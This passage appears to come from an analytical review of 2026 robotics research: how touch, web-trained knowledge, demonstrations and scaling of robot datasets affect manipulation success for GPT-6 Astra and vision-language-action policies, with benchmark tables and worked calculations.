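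He also accepts that learning from data will eventually overtake conventional engineering, so he and his opponents disagree mainly about the order of events. Alongside the editorial, *Science Robotics* published a debate, *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), which MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake spoke for data. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. With more demonstrations, it began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand. Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park defended mathematical models, and Kaelbling warned that systems without them may work for a while and then suddenly fail. But Tedrake is close to Brooks on touch. He said that applying language models directly to robots is not enough, and that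 robots need sensors for force and touch. Rus's laboratory records volunteers' fingertip pressure as they cook.

### Giving Astra a sense of touch

Zhou and colleagues tested how much touch helps GPT-6 Astra under direct control. They used five tasks from UniVTAC, a simulated benchmark in which the gripper has touch sensors. The tasks included putting a bottle on a shelf and plugging in an HDMI cable. Each figure below is the success rate over 100 trials, 20 per task.

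| What Astra received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Camera images | 14% |
| Touch images | 16% |
| Camera images and touch images | 30% |
| Camera images and forces written as text | 50% |
| Camera images and both kinds of touch information | 48% |

The touch images show the raw sensor readings, while the text gives the measured force along each of three axes. The 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 22% for cameras alone and 40% to 60% for cameras with written forces, so touch information clearly helped a lot. Touch without cameras was nearly useless, presumably because the gripper has to find the bottle before it can feel it. In one trial with both kinds of touch information, Astra detected that the vertical force was rising as it inserted the HDMI plug, inferred that something was blocking the plug, corrected the position and continued.

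These results don't show that a model must learn from touch data. Astra's weights were the same in every condition, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it trained the model on touch sensors. Astra had apparently learned enough about forces in general to use three numbers. The results give better support to Brooks's point about the form of the data, since the written forces raised the success rate more than the pictures did. Somebody had to decide to report force along three axes, much as engineers once decided that speech systems should receive frequency bands.

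Yang, Shi and colleagues found much higher success rates in a separate study, *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (October 2026). They tested Astra on all eight UniVTAC tasks and on eleven from OpenViTac, another simulated benchmark, mostly with ten trials per task. They put recorded demonstrations in the model's input, including the movements and, in the trials with touch, the touch images. The table below also includes scores from earlier publications for π0.5 and FTP-1, a learned policy trained on data from several kinds of touch sensor.

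| Controller | UniVTAC | OpenViTac |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 41.1% | 48.6% |
| FTP-1, trained with touch | 62.9% | 61.2% |
| Astra, cameras only | 76.3% | 80.6% |
| Astra, cameras and touch images | 93.8% | 81.8% |

Astra did better with cameras alone than the policy trained with touch. The most likely reason it scored so far above the 14% in Zhou and colleagues' test is that it was given demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues mention none in that comparison, though the sets of tasks also differed. Most tasks needed only one demonstration, cut into twelve segments, so Astra did learn from touch data in a sense, but from very little and without any change to its weights.

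Touch helped on UniVTAC but made almost no difference on OpenViTac, perhaps because of the cameras. Every OpenViTac task has a camera on the robot's wrist, while six of the eight UniVTAC tasks have only a fixed one. Touch raised Astra's average from 72% to 93% on those six tasks and from 90% to 95% on the other two. With so few trials this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a close view can replace much of what touch would provide. Some tasks meant to test touch could also be done by sight, which their designers may not have intended. For example, Astra sorted objects by roughness perfectly from camera images, presumably because the texture was visible.

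Astra did badly at classifying objects by weight, which isn't visible. It was right in five of ten trials with cameras and in four of ten with touch images added, while OpenVTLA, another policy trained with touch, was right 89% of the time. This is the best evidence in either study that learning from touch data matters, at least for properties that aren't visible. OpenVTLA still averaged only 68.7% on OpenViTac, lower than Astra. Yang and colleagues had relaxed the success condition for one task, moving a potato chip without breaking it, but Astra would lead by about 11 points without that task.

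The touch trials in both studies took place in simulation, which is least reliable when modeling contact. OpenViTac's developers compared seven policies in simulation and on real robots and found that the results agreed closely. A policy that does well in the simulator will therefore probably also do relatively well on hardware, but Astra was not among the seven.

### Which of Brooks's claims later work has tested

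Brooks said that current approaches could not learn the tasks people do with their hands, citing as examples fifteen challenges that Holson had proposed for humanoids. One is to hang up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out. Holson sorted the challenges into five categories, each with a bronze, silver and gold level. Physical Intelligence has since reported initial solutions to the gold task in three categories and the silver task in the other two, where the gold task was physically impossible for its robot. Most of the tasks took less than nine hours of data each. The company says its policies for these tasks are often inconsistent, and nobody outside it seems to have checked the results. Still, its models normally rely on cameras and joint positions, so Brooks probably underestimated what robots could learn without a sense of touch.

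Physical Intelligence collected new data for each task, so the result doesn't test the plan Brooks criticised most, which was to learn from human video alone. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry, and that the usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, as in the 1960s. Success with such a gripper also doesn't show whether a five-fingered hand could do a person's work without a rich sense of touch. None of these studies includes his example of finding an object in a bag by feel.

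The work above also doesn't test Brooks's warning about walking robots, because all of it concerns arms. Today's humanoids keep their balance with powerful motors that quickly add energy when the robot starts to tip. If the robot still falls, its metal legs can swing hard into anyone nearby. Small humanoids that seem harmless are a poor guide to larger ones, because a robot twice as large in every dimension has 2³ = 8 times the mass, so the same movement takes about eight times the energy. A simple fall releases 16 times the energy, because the mass also drops from twice the height. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking robot.

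A commenter who appears to work at Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied that factories already accept robots behind barriers and that work on safety standards for humanoids is under way. A humanoid behind a barrier could move boxes but couldn't help an old person out of bed.

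## How much of a language model's knowledge carries over to movement

The four views disagree first about how much a robot gains from what a language model has already learned. Suppose someone tells a robot to put a cup behind a bowl. The robot has to recognise both objects and understand the instruction, then estimate how far away the cup is and how much room there is behind the bowl, and then move in a way that still works when its fingers touch the cup. Text and pictures from the web contain a great deal about objects and instructions, less about distances in centimetres and very little about contact, so a model's knowledge should help less at each step. The evidence from 2026 mostly fits this, although Astra does better at some physical tasks than we'd expect.

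### Recognising objects and following instructions

*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026) reports the largest test with trained policies. Co-training means training a policy on demonstrations from its own robot along with other data that may teach it things the demonstrations leave out. The researchers, most of them at the Toyota Research Institute, trained 89 VLAs on about 4,000 hours of robot and human manipulation data and 50 million image-text samples. They then ran 58,000 trials in simulation and 2,835 on real robots.

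All the policies started from a pretrained vision-language model. The baseline then trained only on 523 hours of recordings of its own type of robot, while the others also trained on additional data. The table shows how the additional data affected performance on unfamiliar scenes, new tasks and spoken-style instructions.

| Added data | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pictures with text about objects and where they are | Clear gains |
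| Written descriptions of the robot's recorded movements | Clear gains, larger when GPT-5 wrote the descriptions than when a script did |
| Recordings from other robots | Clear gains |
| Videos of people, with written descriptions | Clear gains |
| Videos, with the motion turned into learned codes | Gains only when robot data was scarce |
| The robot's movements as discrete tokens | No significant gain |

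The unfamiliar scenes had different lighting, colours, textures and camera settings. The new tasks used familiar objects in ways the robot hadn't practised, such as picking out the "red food". The language test used a real two-armed robot, and an instruction might refer to pens as "writing tools" or to a brush as "the handle with soft bristles". A policy trained on all the helpful data combined succeeded in 72.6% of trials on the new simulated tasks.

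None of the added data made a significant difference to performance on familiar tasks in familiar scenes. The three most helpful kinds of data all paired text with pictures or video. Both results suggest that the added knowledge mostly helped the policies recognise objects and understand instructions, and did little to improve movements already covered in their training.

A policy can also lose knowledge it started with. Training only on robot data eroded what the vision-language model had learned about pictures and text. Continuing to train on pictures with text as well preserved that knowledge and helped the robot with objects missing from the robot data.

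π0.5 first learned its movements as discrete FAST tokens, but in Lin and colleagues' test, these tokens made policies worse at new tasks. The researchers suggest that such exact tokens push the network towards precise movements and away from features that apply more widely. Adding recordings from other robots reduced the harm, so the tokens may still be useful with a dataset as large as Physical Intelligence's. But Zha and colleagues found that describing movements in plain English worked better than FAST tokens, which makes it more likely that the form of the training data matters.

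Co-training may also have improved precise movement in one experiment. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned their best policy on 200 demonstrations of each of three long tasks, such as packing items into a string bag, and it completed an average of 90.2% of the work. A policy without co-training more often failed to align a bottle cap or grasp a transparent cup. However, the best policy had also learned from 1,150 hours of recordings from other robots, so the gain may not have come from the pictures and text.

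### Astra's uneven results

Astra's results on RoboDojo vary sharply by type of task. This table gives the success rates that Zhang and colleagues report for Astra in zero-shot trials, along with the rates for DM0.5 (the best public policy overall) and for the best public policy on each type of task.

| Type of task | Astra | DM0.5 | Best public policy for the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes (generalization) | 30.50% | 10.95% | 17.00% |
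| Open-ended instructions | 31.00% | 2.08% | 4.42% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 47.44% |
| Long sequences | 8.25% | 19.50% | 32.25% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 20.42% |

The tasks with open-ended instructions give the fairest comparison between Astra and the public policies. According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the benchmark has no demonstrations of these tasks, so neither Astra nor the public policies had practised them. Astra succeeded about seven times as often as the best public policy, though part of that lead may come from the written task descriptions that only the language models received. On the precision tasks, by contrast, Astra succeeded in only 16 of 400 trials.

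Individual tasks differ even more. In push_T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, Astra succeeded 60% of the time and the best public policy 0.7%. In make_kong, a mahjong task, the robot has to find the tile that matches the one its opponent has played. Astra never succeeded, while the best policy succeeded 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe one failed trial in which Astra selected the right tile, so its mistakes were not always about the game. Astra also failed every trial of tic-tac-toe, where the best policy succeeded 58.7% of the time. A policy that has practised placing the pieces can evidently do better than a model that knows the rules but can't place the pieces reliably.

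Push_T is harder to explain, because the gripper touches the block throughout. Astra also did well at folding clothes, scoring 76.4 out of 100 with partial credit, compared with 57.5 for the best of four leading public policies. But it never succeeded at putting tubes into a rack, where the best policy managed 59.3%. One plausible explanation is that pushing and folding tolerate small errors. The robot can push again if the block ends up a centimetre off, but a tube a centimetre from its hole doesn't go in. Astra may therefore struggle more with small tolerances than with contact itself.

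Zhou and colleagues found a similar divide when they sorted 164 tasks from five benchmarks by what each one required. Astra succeeded in 73.45% of trials that tested understanding of the task but only 36.19% of those that tested precision. These totals exaggerate the difference because nearly half of the precision trials, and none of the understanding trials, came from RoboCasa GR1. Astra did badly at everything on that benchmark, which uses a humanoid with multi-fingered hands. On RoboTwin 2.0, which uses two arms with ordinary grippers, Astra succeeded in most precision trials (77.5%), compared with 91.67% of understanding trials. That gap is about 14 percentage points, compared with 37 across all five benchmarks.

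### What an error of three centimetres does

If a model misjudges how far away a cup is, it also misjudges how far the cup is to the side. Suppose the cup appears *u* pixels to the right of the image's centre, the camera's focal length is *f* pixels, and the cup is at depth *Z*, the distance measured straight ahead from the camera. The cup's sideways position is then

*X* = *uZ* / *f*.

With *u* = 120, *f* = 600 and *Z* = 60 cm, the cup is 12 cm to the right. If the model overestimates the depth by 3 cm, it puts the cup at 12.6 cm. The sideways error is only 6 mm, but the error in the direction the camera faces is the full 3 cm. If the camera looks straight down, this is an error in height.

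Zhou and colleagues tested how well Astra handles this on four hard LIBERO-Plus tasks, with ten trials per task. In the table below, the camera parameters are the focal length and the other numbers that relate a position in the image to a position in the room. A depth map gives the correct depth at every pixel.

| What Astra received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Camera images | 47.5% |
| Images and camera parameters | 60.0% |
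| Images and camera parameters, with instructions to estimate depth first | 62.5% |
| Images and a tool that gives the exact position of any chosen point | 60.0% |
| Images and a depth map | 67.5% |

Each rate comes from 40 trials, so the 95% confidence interval is about 33% to 63% for images alone and about 52% to 80% with the depth map. Better depth information probably helps, but most of the differences in the table are too small to interpret.

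In three example trials, Astra's depth estimates were off by an average of 1.91, 3.81 and 3.40 cm. The estimates rose and fell with the true depth as the arm moved, so the model wasn't guessing a typical value each time. This accuracy is impressive for a model that works from pictures, and it is good enough to approach an object. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Astra also picked up the object in all eight trials with the camera images turned upside down.

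A position estimate that is off by 3 cm isn't good enough to grasp most objects in a single attempt. If a gripper opens to a width *w* and the object is *d* wide, the room on each side is (*w* − *d*) / 2. A gripper that opens to 8 cm has 0.5 cm to spare on each side of a closed jar 7 cm wide. With a sideways error of 3 cm, one finger comes down on the lid, and only an object up to 2 cm wide, such as a thick pen, would still fit between the fingers. An error in height is just as harmful. If the gripper stops 3 cm too high, it may close on air, and if it aims 3 cm too low, it hits the table.

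Closed-loop control makes up for some of this, since the wrist camera gets a better view as the gripper approaches the object. This is presumably why the model can succeed in most trials even though its depth estimates are so far off. But each correction uses a step, and some mistakes knock the object over before the model can correct them.

Even with an exact depth map, Astra still failed about a third of the time. In one trial without depth information, it moved too far towards a drawer handle and hit the corner of the cabinet. To avoid that, the model needs to know how much free space the arm has along its path as well as where the handle is.

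### Motion that has to fit the scene

*Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (Pikus, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) separates movement from the other abilities more directly. The researchers, at the company Luma AI, gave a small open vision-language model, Qwen 3.6 27B, control of a simulated two-armed robot. Depth cameras and separate software measured the objects' positions, so the model didn't have to estimate them. On tasks from RoboLab, the model's plan named the right objects, destination and order in 95% of scenes, but the model completed the task in only 8.3%.

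The model's commands explain the difference, since only 36% of the movements it requested were correct. Another 32% were physically impossible for the robot, 15% had the right aim but the wrong pose, and 16% were pointless, such as moving an empty gripper across the table. In one trial, the model stopped the gripper 0.6 cm above a box of butter and closed the fingers, so it failed to pick up the box.

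Pikus and colleagues then trained the model on 40 simple tasks in simulation, first on its own successful attempts and then by reinforcement learning. None of the tasks came from RoboLab, and the training used no recordings of real robots. Afterwards 85% of the model's movements were correct, and it completed 74.0% of the RoboLab tasks, about as many as Astra with the same tools (72.2%). The trained model agreed with the original on the objects and their order in more than 90% of scenes, so the training mainly improved its movement. This model had therefore learned from text and pictures what a task required, but very little about how to move.

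They also found a trained policy with the opposite weakness. MolmoAct2, a VLA, put a Rubik's cube into a bowl in all three trials. When they asked it to put the cube *behind* the bowl, it failed all three, often by putting the cube inside. Three trials are very few, but the pictures and text that Lin and colleagues added should reduce this kind of mistake.

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-GeoMotion, to isolate the same problem in Astra. Its 36 scenes use familiar objects and simple goals, and the difficulty is in the geometry. In one group of scenes, the robot has to turn a long bar while carrying it through a narrow opening. In others, it has to stand a book in a tight slot, or pick up a mango across its short side and carry it past a vase. Astra succeeded zero-shot in 4 of the 36 scenes, or 11.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 25%. Astra's knowledge included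 what the result should look like, but the bar got stuck, the book fell over and the gripper knocked over the vase.

Many of these failures involve a movement that makes sense by itself but interferes with the next one. In a LIBERO-Plus task, Astra opened a drawer to put a bowl in it, which then blocked its way to the bowl. On a real robot, it gripped a block correctly but turned the wrist so far inwards that the joint had no range left for placing the block.

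Astra also does better when it can describe movement in terms close to ordinary language. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, it succeeded in 18.06% of RoboDojo trials when it gave a direction and a distance, 15.56% when it gave coordinates for the gripper, and 9.72% when it had to choose joint angles. Some of its apparent skill at movement therefore depends on the inverse kinematics software that converts its instructions into joint angles.

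Controlling multi-fingered hands is further from anything Astra could have learned from text. On RoboCasa GR1, Astra succeeded in 18.96% of trials even with demonstrations in its input, while a vision-language-action model trained on such demonstrations succeeded in 57.29%. With real multi-fingered hands, Astra failed in all three attempts to grasp an object without help, but succeeded in all three when a person had written the finger movements.

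### Whether demonstrations help

If Astra lacks knowledge of movement, a demonstration in its input might supply it. Learning from examples in the input, without any change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. Published results on this seem to contradict one another.

| Test | What Astra was shown | Trials per condition | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, 34 tasks | One demonstration: images and gripper poses | 340 | 22.9% | 17.9% |
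| RoboDojo, 34 tasks | One demonstration: the motion described in prose | 340 | 22.9% | 12.9% |
| LIBERO-Plus, 5 tasks | Video frames, movements and written steps | 50 | 64% | 86% |
| Real robot, 5 tasks | One demonstration of a similar task | 25 | 40% | 80% |
| SIMPLE, 4 humanoid tasks | Notes, movements and programs prepared from training demonstrations | Not given with the result | 70.8% | 90.8% |

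The first two rows come from Zhang and colleagues, the next two from Zhou and colleagues, and the last from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*.

Chance can explain only part of the conflict. In the RoboDojo test with images, the demonstration turned 31 failures into successes and 48 successes into failures. If the demonstration made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur roughly 7% of the time, so the drop from 22.9% to 17.9% is weak evidence of harm. The prose version turned 18 failures into successes and 52 successes into failures, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. On LIBERO-Plus, 86% was the best result from seven ways of presenting the demonstrations, so it probably overstates the benefit somewhat.

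The format of the demonstrations clearly matters. On LIBERO-Plus, video frames alone left the success rate at 64%, and the first and last frames alone lowered it to 46%. Written steps raised it to 78%, and frames together with recorded movements raised it to 82%. So one kind of demonstration seems to have done harm even in a test whose main result was a large gain. But format can't be the full explanation, because the images and poses in the RoboDojo test were much like the frames and movements that worked well on LIBERO-Plus.

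A better explanation is that the demonstration matched the test more closely in LIBERO-Plus than in RoboDojo. Both groups showed Astra the same task in a different scene. In the RoboDojo test, the demonstration came from another layout, so a model that copied its coordinates would often reach for the wrong place. LIBERO-Plus changes one feature of a scene at a time. Several of these changes, such as new lighting, a new background or a reworded instruction, leave the objects where they were, so the recorded movements would still nearly fit. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that Astra may have copied positions from the example, though they didn't test this.

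Whether demonstrations help also depends on why Astra fails without them. On the 15 RoboDojo tasks with no zero-shot successes in the matched trials, demonstrations with images produced two successes in 150 trials, and the prose versions produced none. If Astra knows what to do but can't place a tube accurately enough, seeing another tube placed correctly won't make it more accurate. An unsuitable strategy is easier to correct. With demonstrations, Astra's success rate on LIBERO-GeoMotion rose from 11.1% to 50.0%, and in the scenes with two mugs it went from none out of four to all four. On the real robot, Astra had sometimes tried to reach inside a cup for objects it couldn't grasp. After seeing one demonstration, it poured them out in all five trials.

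The amount of preparation also matters. On RoboDojo, the benchmark where single demonstrations didn't help, the Joint Research Team's knowledge packages raised Astra's success rate under direct control from 15.56% to 29.67%, so in-context learning can help on these tasks. The benefit was smaller on tasks that differed from those Astra had studied, and Astra did worst on the open-ended tasks, for which it had only demonstrations of other tasks to study.

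Together, the experiments suggest that demonstrations help Astra when they closely resemble the test, include the actual movements and correct a poor strategy. They help little when the task requires more accuracy than Astra has, and they can mislead it when the objects have moved. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly, for example by giving Astra the same demonstration while gradually moving the objects further from their original positions.

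### What each view can claim

Researchers who build vision-language-action models (VLAs) can claim that training on pictures and text makes a policy better at recognising objects and understanding instructions. They can also point out that policies trained on demonstrations are far more precise than Astra and far better at controlling multi-fingered hands. Lin and colleagues' results don't support the stronger claim that knowledge from the web improves the movements a robot has already practised.

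Supporters of direct control can argue that a general-purpose model can do more than choose the next step. Astra can estimate depth to within a few centimetres, push and fold objects, and adopt a new way of moving after one demonstration. It is uncertain whether these abilities came from broad training, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about Astra's training data. The small model that Pikus and colleagues used gives reason for caution, because it understood nearly every task but needed training on movement before it could carry them out. That training took place entirely in simulation, which also counts against the idea that a model must learn to move from recordings of real robots.

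People who favour predictive models would expect failures like Astra's on LIBERO-GeoMotion from a controller that doesn't work out the consequences of its movements. But Zhou and colleagues tested only Astra on that benchmark, so there is no evidence yet that a world model would do better. On RoboCasa GR1, a world action model succeeded in 60.50% of trials and the best VLA in 57.29%. Because these scores are close, most of their lead over Astra probably comes from practice with the robot's hands, which both models had.

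Some evidence supports the view that dexterity needs touch and engineering. In the Joint Research Team's trials on real robots, Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. Touch information did help it with insertion in simulation. Yet on Zhou and colleagues' real robot, one demonstration without touch information raised Astra's success at fitting a block into a close-fitting cup from two of five trials to four of five. Ten trials can't settle the matter, but they suggest that some failures that seem to come from a missing sense of touch come from a lack of practice.

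## Whether enough robot data can be gathered

If some of Astra's failures come from a lack of practice, more recordings could help robots, provided someone can collect enough of them. The largest collections now come from people who do the work themselves, with no robot present. Goldberg's 100,000-year gap may therefore make the task look harder than it is, because he compared language models' data with teleoperated data.

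### Where the recordings come from

| Source | What it records | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The robot's own camera images and movements | High, since every hour needs a robot and an operator | Natural speed and, usually, touch |
| Handheld grippers | Camera images and the gripper's path | Lower, since no robot is needed | The limits of a robot's arm |
| Cameras worn at work | What the wearer sees | Low, since people can record while they work | Exact hand movements and forces |
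| Simulation | Every position and movement in the simulated scene | Computing time and the work of building scenes | Realistic contact |
| Robots in use | Real work, including failures | Customers may cover it | Jobs that robots can't do yet |

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, relied mainly on handheld grippers for a VLA that it presented in July 2026. As *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) explains, people carried grippers fitted with cameras through homes, offices, factories and outdoor spaces. The software stores each movement relative to the gripper's current pose:

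*a* = *T*<sub>now</sub><sup>−1</sup> *T*<sub>later</sub>

Each *T* is a matrix that encodes a pose. If the gripper moves 3 cm in the direction it points, the result is "3 cm forward", whether it points at a window or a door. The result is also the same whether a hand or a motor moved the gripper, so a robot can learn from a person's recording.

Handheld grippers reduce the need for robot recordings but haven't removed it, because a person's arm can reach places that a robot's can't, and the recordings contain nothing about the robot's joints or wheels. Xiaomi therefore added a second phase of training with about 10,000 hours of data, more than 7,200 of them from its own robots.

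Video from a worn camera needs more processing because it contains no measurements of movement. *From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for LingBot-VLA 2.0, a model from the company Robbyant. A vision-language model first discards videos in which nobody handles an object. Other software then estimates the camera's position in every frame and the pose of the hands relative to the camera. Together, these estimates give the path of each hand through the room.

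The camera's position matters because the wearer's head moves. If the wearer turns left, a hand resting on the table shifts right in the picture. For training, the software expresses the hand's future path relative to where the camera is now, which removes the effect of later head movements.

The estimates are often poor. Wu and colleagues kept only about 10,000 of 20,000 hours of video, and one of their checks required a valid hand pose in only a fifth of a clip's frames.

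In late 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that video of people helps a VLA much more if the model has already trained on a wide variety of robot recordings. For a model trained this way, adding the video nearly doubled performance in situations that only the video covered. This suggests that human video supplements robot data more than it replaces it. An experiment by BAAI, a Chinese research institute, suggests the opposite. According to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models*, BAAI's Orca learned from 125,000 hours of video with no movement labels and matched π0.5, though on only five manipulation tasks.

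Synthetic data can also supplement a small collection of robot data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* presents a model that generates images and video of robot scenes. Using this generated data raised π0.5's success rate on difficult real-world tasks outside its training conditions from 36.9% to 63.2%.

### How fast the datasets have grown

The company Generalist has reported the largest totals of robot data, starting in November 2025 with *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, January 2026) described Robbyant's first model.

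| Date | Model | Hours | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | π0 | About 10,000 | Teleoperation |
| November 2025 | GEN-0 | 270,000 | People with wearable devices |
| January 2026 | LingBot-VLA | About 20,000 | Teleoperation of nine types of robot |
| April 2026 | GEN-1 | Over 500,000 | People with wearable devices |
| July 2026 | LingBot-VLA 2.0 | About 60,000 | 50,000 hours from robots, 10,000 of human video |
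| July 2026 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Over 100,000 | Handheld grippers |

The developers counted these hours themselves, but Generalist's figures are consistent with each other. In November it claimed to be adding more than 10,000 hours a week, and its reported total rose from 270,000 to 500,000 hours in five months, or about 10,500 a week. The company gave no total for its next model, GEN-1.5, released in August 2026.

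An hour of data from one dataset may also be more useful than an hour from another. Robbyant collected 90,000 hours of robot data for its second model and discarded 40,000 because of faults such as jerky movement, robots standing still, blurred video, and video that didn't match the recorded positions. Generalist compared eight pretraining datasets and concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume.

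Generalist records 10,000 hours of activity a week, or about 59 years of activity per year, so it would need around 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years of data. More spending could shorten that time. Assuming it costs $10 an hour to record a person, half a million hours, about a year of recording at Generalist's rate, would cost $5 million. The full 100,000 years, or 876 million hours, would cost about $8.8 billion, which is a lot for a robotics company but not impossible.

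Little is known about what the people in these recordings earn. Generalist says its wearable devices have recorded "millions of activities" in places including homes, warehouses and factories. Its announcements include no information about pay, how people agreed to be recorded, or what else the company may do with the recordings.

Consent is also a problem for bystanders. Robbyant's filter removes videos in which another person's hands appear prominently, because they would confuse the training, so the cameras evidently film people other than the wearer. A worker's agreement to wear a camera doesn't mean that colleagues or family members agreed to appear.

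### What a scaling law would predict

Whether these totals are enough depends on how much each additional hour helps. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts how a model's error falls as its training data grows. Generalist uses a power law:

*L*(*D*) = (*D*<sub>c</sub> / *D*)<sup>*α*</sup>

*L* is the error on a task after fine-tuning and *D* is the amount of pretraining data. *D*<sub>c</sub> and *α* are constants that researchers estimate from their results. Ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10<sup>−*α*</sup>, however much data there was to begin with.

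If the exponent *α* is 0.1, ten times as much data reduces the error by about 21%. If *α* is 0.3, the same increase cuts the error by about half. To halve the error when *α* is 0.1, a company would need 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 times as much data.

At 10,000 hours a week, going from 500,000 hours of data to 5 million would take almost nine years. Depending on the exponent in Generalist's formula, those nine years of recording could halve the error or reduce it by about a fifth. Generalist doesn't state the exponent in the text.

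The formula also allows the error to fall to zero with enough data, which can't be literally true. People do the same task in different ways, so even a perfect model couldn't always predict what a particular person will do next.

### What the companies measured

The error in these laws is usually prediction error. Researchers hold back some recordings, use the model to predict the next movement and measure how far the prediction is from what the person did. This is easy because it needs no robot, but it can be a misleading guide to whether a robot would complete the task. A policy that goes around a bottle on the left when the demonstrator went around it on the right has a large error and may still reach the cup. One that stays within a few millimetres of the demonstration may miss a small hole.

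Generalist pretrained versions of GEN-0 on different amounts of data, then fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks. More pretraining data lowered the prediction error on every set. The company also compared the versions on real robots in blind tests, and success rates rose with more pretraining data. The gains were large even with only 5.6 hours of recordings of the task itself.

The tests of GEN-1 show the effect of pretraining more clearly. On three tasks (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones), a model with no pretraining succeeded 19% of the time on average, GEN-0 64% and GEN-1 99%. The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pretraining helps. The rise to 99% is weaker evidence for the effect of data, because Generalist also changed the training methods and used reinforcement learning. Still, GEN-1 needed only about one hour of robot data per task.

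GEN-1.5 needed even less data for short, simple tasks. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten tasks after the model received a single demonstration in its input. Ten small updates to its weights, using five minutes of recordings per task, raised this to 83%. The model's prediction error was still falling after eight months of pretraining. Generalist ran all of these tests itself and offers GEN-1 only to selected partners, so outsiders can't easily repeat the tests.

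Robbyant measured task success directly. On 25 tasks, the success rate rose steadily as the pretraining data increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, and the trend was roughly the same for each of the three types of robot tested. But that increase is less than sevenfold, which is a narrow range for establishing a power law. The absolute success rates were also low. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, LingBot-VLA succeeded in 16.87% of trials and π0.5 in 13.00%, after training on 130 demonstrations of each task. Robbyant has released the model, code and benchmark data, so its claims are the easiest to check.

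Xiaomi's experiments cover a smaller range than the headline figure suggests, because the company limited its scaling tests to about 20,000 hours of recordings to save computing power. It then gave every version of the model the same second phase of training and tested each one on four household jobs, including storing shoes and packing a bag, in rooms and with objects new to the model.

| Pretraining data | Success rate |
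|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

The failure rates for the last three rows are 47%, 31% and 25%, and they fit a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. If the trend continued, 100,000 hours of data would reduce failures to around 15%, and reducing them to 1% would take roughly 900 million hours. Three results from one laboratory can't support a prediction that far out, but they suggest that making a robot reliable through pretraining alone would take a very large amount of data. In practice, companies fine-tune the model on the job they want done, as Generalist did to reach 99% success. When Xiaomi did the same for four new tasks, with less than ten hours of data per task on average, its model succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for π0.5.

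The Decoder's headline, that more data beats bigger models, fits the prediction errors better than it fits the robots' performance. Increasing the data eightfold, from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, raised the success rate by 22 percentage points. Using a model four times as large, trained on the same data, raised it by 18 points, from 61% to 79%. Generalist also found that its models with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data early on, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving.

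### More homes or more hours

Black and colleagues at Physical Intelligence tested how the variety of training data affects π0.5, separately from the amount of data. They trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 places, and set the length of training so that every version saw the same number of distinct examples. They then tested the versions in mock homes that were not in the training data.

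Scores on four chores generally rose with the number of homes in the training data. The robot also got better at picking up the object a person named, and it improved faster with familiar kinds of object than with unfamiliar ones. Since the number of examples stayed the same, the variety of homes must explain most of the gain. This makes the data problem look more manageable, because the company's mobile robots had recorded only about 400 hours in all. A team with time to record another 100 hours should probably do so in new homes.

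But data from the 104 places was not enough by itself. Scores fell a long way when the researchers left out the recordings from other robots and the rest of the earlier training mixture, even for a version that had trained in the test homes. The omitted data evidently taught the model things about handling objects that it didn't learn from the homes alone.

### Xiaomi's result on RoboDojo

Xiaomi pretrained its Xiaomi-Robotics-1 model on over 100,000 hours of recordings, and the model had an average success rate of 13.93% on RoboDojo's simulated tasks. That was the best published result when Xiaomi reported it, about twice π0.5's 6.91%, but it is very low for a model trained on so much data.

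Xiaomi's model trailed three other controllers overall partly for reasons unrelated to the amount of data. Xiaomi gave it no past images, so it couldn't remember an object that had left the scene, and it succeeded in only 6.56% of the memory trials. It also succeeded in only 3.58% of the open-ended trials, for which the benchmark has no demonstrations. On the other three groups of tasks in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, which mostly need practised movement, the model with 100,000 hours of recordings averaged 19.8%. That put it ahead of DM0.5 (15.7%) and Astra (14.3%), which had both beaten it overall, and slightly behind the third controller, a VLA called G0.5 from the robot maker Galaxea (21.8%).

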